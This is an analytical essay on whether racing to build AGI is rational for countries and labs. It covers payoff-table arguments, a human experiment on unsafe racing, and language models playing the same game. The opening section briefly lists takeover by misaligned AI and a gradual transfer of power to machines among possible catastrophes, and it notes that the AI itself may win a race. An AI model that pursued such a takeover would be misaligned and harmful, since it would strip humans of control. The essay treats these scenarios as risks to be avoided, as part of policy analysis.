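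### The case that racing is a mistake

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. It is chiefly about states. As it reconstructs the case for racing, there are four premises:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else.
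- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. They list five possible catastrophes: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of alignment removes only the first. If each catastrophe had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be 14%, and perfect alignment would cut it only to 11.5%. Preventing the other four requires treaties, laws and institutions, which faster AI research does little to speed up.

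Racing also undermines safety research. A test showing that a model is too dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. This partly answers Amodei's point that safety researchers need capable models to learn from, because a slower pace gives them more time with each model.

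The article then questions the second premise. A country with AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Rivals who fall behind can steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or bomb them. Self-improving AI might open up a large gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would hold the advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues that if states put survival first and believe superintelligence would bring decisive military power, those same beliefs make a race likely to end in war between great powers.

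As for the fourth premise, no rival is certain to race, and a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival would race regardless.

They summarise each step of the argument in a payoff table. The numbers below are one country's payoffs in each of the four tables.

| Stage of the argument | Both pace | It races alone | Both race | It paces alone |
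|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas, so counting the dangers doesn't change the best reply. The article's claim that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row is true only in the narrow sense that racing and pacing are equally good if the rival paces. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Only the last row is a stag hunt, in which a country should pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is more than one-third.

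The conclusion therefore depends on how much the countries would gain from cooperation, and the article doesn't estimate how likely they are to cooperate. A footnote also notes that if extinction is much worse than an opponent's victory, racing together could be worse than pacing alone. Pacing would then be better whatever the rival did.

### From countries to companies

Much of this changes when the racers are companies rather than countries. Google can't go to war with OpenAI, and a commercial lead falls far short of world domination, so the prize and some of the dangers are smaller. The argument about time for safety research applies unchanged. Cooperation might be easier to enforce, because a government can bind its own companies, whereas no higher authority can bind the United States and China.

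The appeal to self-interest is weaker for companies, however. A country that causes a catastrophe loses its own people, while a company loses its value and most of the harm falls on others. Racing can therefore be a reasonable bet for a shareholder even when it would be a terrible policy for a country. The article also casts doubt on whether an AGI race was under way in 2025, partly on the grounds that researchers still moved between leading labs. But hiring away a rival's researchers is one of the ways companies compete.

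It is harder to explain racing as a mistake when leaders such as Amodei and Musk have clearly thought about the danger. They may still overestimate what they would gain by winning, since most leads have been brief. Many labs could make this same mistake because the people who start frontier labs are a biased sample. Someone who thought AGI was worth little, or could wait, would probably have started a different company. If leaders came to expect short leads and kept racing just as hard, overestimating the gains could not be the explanation.

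A decision can also be a mistake because nobody seriously considered the alternative. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, observes that people who feared a machine seizing control of the world often responded by trying to build a safer one first. She thought that preventing such machines from being built, at least while nobody knew how dangerous they were, was an obvious option that deserved attention. She found it odd that people enthusiastically took on enormous difficulties in alignment research but treated the difficulty of slowing down as a reason not to try.

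Scientists have paused research over safety concerns before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers largely observed the halt until a conference agreed on safety rules the following year. The precedent is imperfect because those biologists had no products to sell or investors to repay.

The neglect has lessened since 2022, now that more than a thousand lab employees have signed a statement on pacing. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, also objects to comparing AI with an arms race, because one side can win an arms race by pulling ahead, whereas the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself.

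### Talk that creates a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of describing AI development as a race, as distinct from the risks of an actual race. If a company constantly hears that its rivals will do anything to win, it may cut corners to keep up. Its rivals may then do the same, which gives each company good evidence for a belief that was false at first.

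Talk can do this only if the labs are in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma they would race anyway. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. A lab that believes this keeps developing the technology, which gives the other labs a reason to believe it too.

American talk about China may be an example. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" to win the race. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that same year that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI.

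Among companies, cause and effect are harder to separate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that race talk also reflected real changes, including competition for a small pool of researchers. Google declared its first "code red" in response to a rival product that people were already using, not to a slogan. And when the leaders of the main labs talked about slowing down in September 2026, Google and Anthropic kept releasing new models. Labs plan releases months ahead, so two months of releases can't show whether the talk had an effect. If a year of such talk didn't change the behavior of labs that believed one another, talk would be a poor explanation for the race.

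### What 340 people did in a simulated race

Experiments can show whether people race without investors to please or a market to drive them out. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the study. Their average age was about 28, 44% were from South Africa, and they were not a student sample.

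Each participant ran a company in a race against one other person. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. A safe choice earned 1 unit if the rival also chose safe development and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 if the rival chose safe development and 2 if not. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

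Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

If two players were safe throughout a nine-round race, each would expect 59 units. A player who was always safe against an unsafe rival would get 5.4. The table gives the payoffs for the other two combinations, then how often a theoretical model predicts unsafe choices and how often people made them from the second round on.

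| Maximum risk | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | Predicted unsafe | Observed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

When the maximum setback risk is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two players who race even do slightly better than two who don't. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs for always-safe and always-unsafe play form a stag hunt. But players could change course every round, and against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize. With a 60% maximum, that choice carries a setback risk of under 7%, which helps explain why the model predicts so much unsafe play at that level.

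People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had expected. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added a 10% group, whose members played unsafe only about eight points more often than the others. At 90%, two players who always raced would each expect to lose almost nine-tenths of what they could have earned by being safe, yet more than half of all choices were unsafe. Those choices are hard to call good calculation, and the players faced no market pressure to make them.

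The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. A player otherwise 50% likely to play unsafe was about 70% likely to do so after the rival had. In a separate analysis that allows each pair its own general tendency, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to move someone from 50% to 57%. The effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to be unsafe again. This may be because some people play unsafe most of the time, which also puts them ahead. The researchers looked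 for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

They also built a model of selection in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. It reproduces the general pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when earnings have little effect on whom players copy. With the best-fitting values, a player who compares himself with someone earning 50 units more copies that person 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore offers little support for Alchian's kind of selection as an explanation of the players' behavior.

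### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), again including Han, had seven language models play the game in August for *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time, but varied far more from one player to another than any single model did. Opus 5 responded to the risk much more than people did, making unsafe choices in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest.

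These figures are not good evidence of how Google or Anthropic behaves, because they depend heavily on a few words of instruction. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

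Models differ just as much in other games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 written scenarios about high-stakes conflicts. On average, the models chose the action that was best for everyone in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. In theory the gap should be bigger, because in a stag hunt the best joint outcome is also an equilibrium. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 70% of the stag hunts, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18% and 85%.

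We can't infer from either kind of player how often a company's board would race. The people in the experiment were competing for £2, had at most two minutes for each choice, and couldn't talk to their rival or ask anyone for advice. A setback hit only the winner, so the danger was more like a product recall than an extinction. Boards have expert staff, legal duties and far more to lose. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary people will race against a stranger without any commercial pressure, and it gives some reason to think they respond to what the stranger does. That makes similar behaviour in a boardroom plausible.

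### Do people compete too hard?

In a standard contest experiment, players spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is 100, a player who spends $x$ against a rival who spends $y$ expects

$$100\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x.$$

In equilibrium, both players spend 25 and expect a profit of 25. Roman Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 experiments and found that people typically spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. At that rate, each player spends 43 and expects a profit of only 7. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about 40% of participants spent money to win a prize of zero, so some people evidently value winning for itself. A lab leader who also does would race harder than the profits justify.

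Confusion can produce the same result. A player who picked amounts between 0 and 100 at random would spend 50 on average, twice the equilibrium. In the AI race experiment, a player who chose at random would be unsafe half the time, which would look like restraint when the maximum risk was 10% or 60% and recklessness when it was 90%. The results roughly fit that pattern, in that people were unsafe more often than theory predicts only at 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't simply repeat the overspending found in contests.

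Fernández Domingos and Han review other tournament experiments, which found that people often take bigger risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. Experiments on patent races are closer to the labs' situation, but few of them let a risky choice both speed up a player and add to its danger. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) as the exception, which studied a repeated patent race in which progress was uncertain.

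### Observations that separate the explanations

Much of the labs' familiar behaviour fits all four explanations, so it doesn't show which ones apply. A leader who warns of catastrophe and releases a stronger model the next month may be betting that his own lab will be careful enough, giving in to pressure from investors, overestimating the benefits of winning or assuming that the other labs will continue anyway. Heavy spending on chips, quick responses to a rival's launch and calls for a law that binds every lab also fit all four.

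No lab has ever had proof that every rival had stopped, but a lab's response to such proof would reveal much more about why it races. It would show whether the lab races because it expects others to or because it follows demand. It would also test the other two explanations, since a leader who had calculated that a careless rival must not win would slow down, while one who badly overrated the prize would carry on.

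Market pressure is easier to judge after a lab has slowed down on its own. Anthropic's latest delay will be a better test than Mythos once its effects on the company are visible. If customers and researchers leave for OpenAI or Google, Anthropic was right to fear the market. If they stay, other labs will find it harder to say that they have no choice but to keep racing.

A lab's private forecasts could show whether its decision to race was a calculation or a mistake. If a leader expected only a brief lead and thought that slowing down alone would remove most of a 10% danger, he could hardly defend racing as a calculation. If he instead forecast a lasting lead, outsiders could eventually check the forecast's accuracy against how long the lead lasted. The labs have not published such forecasts.
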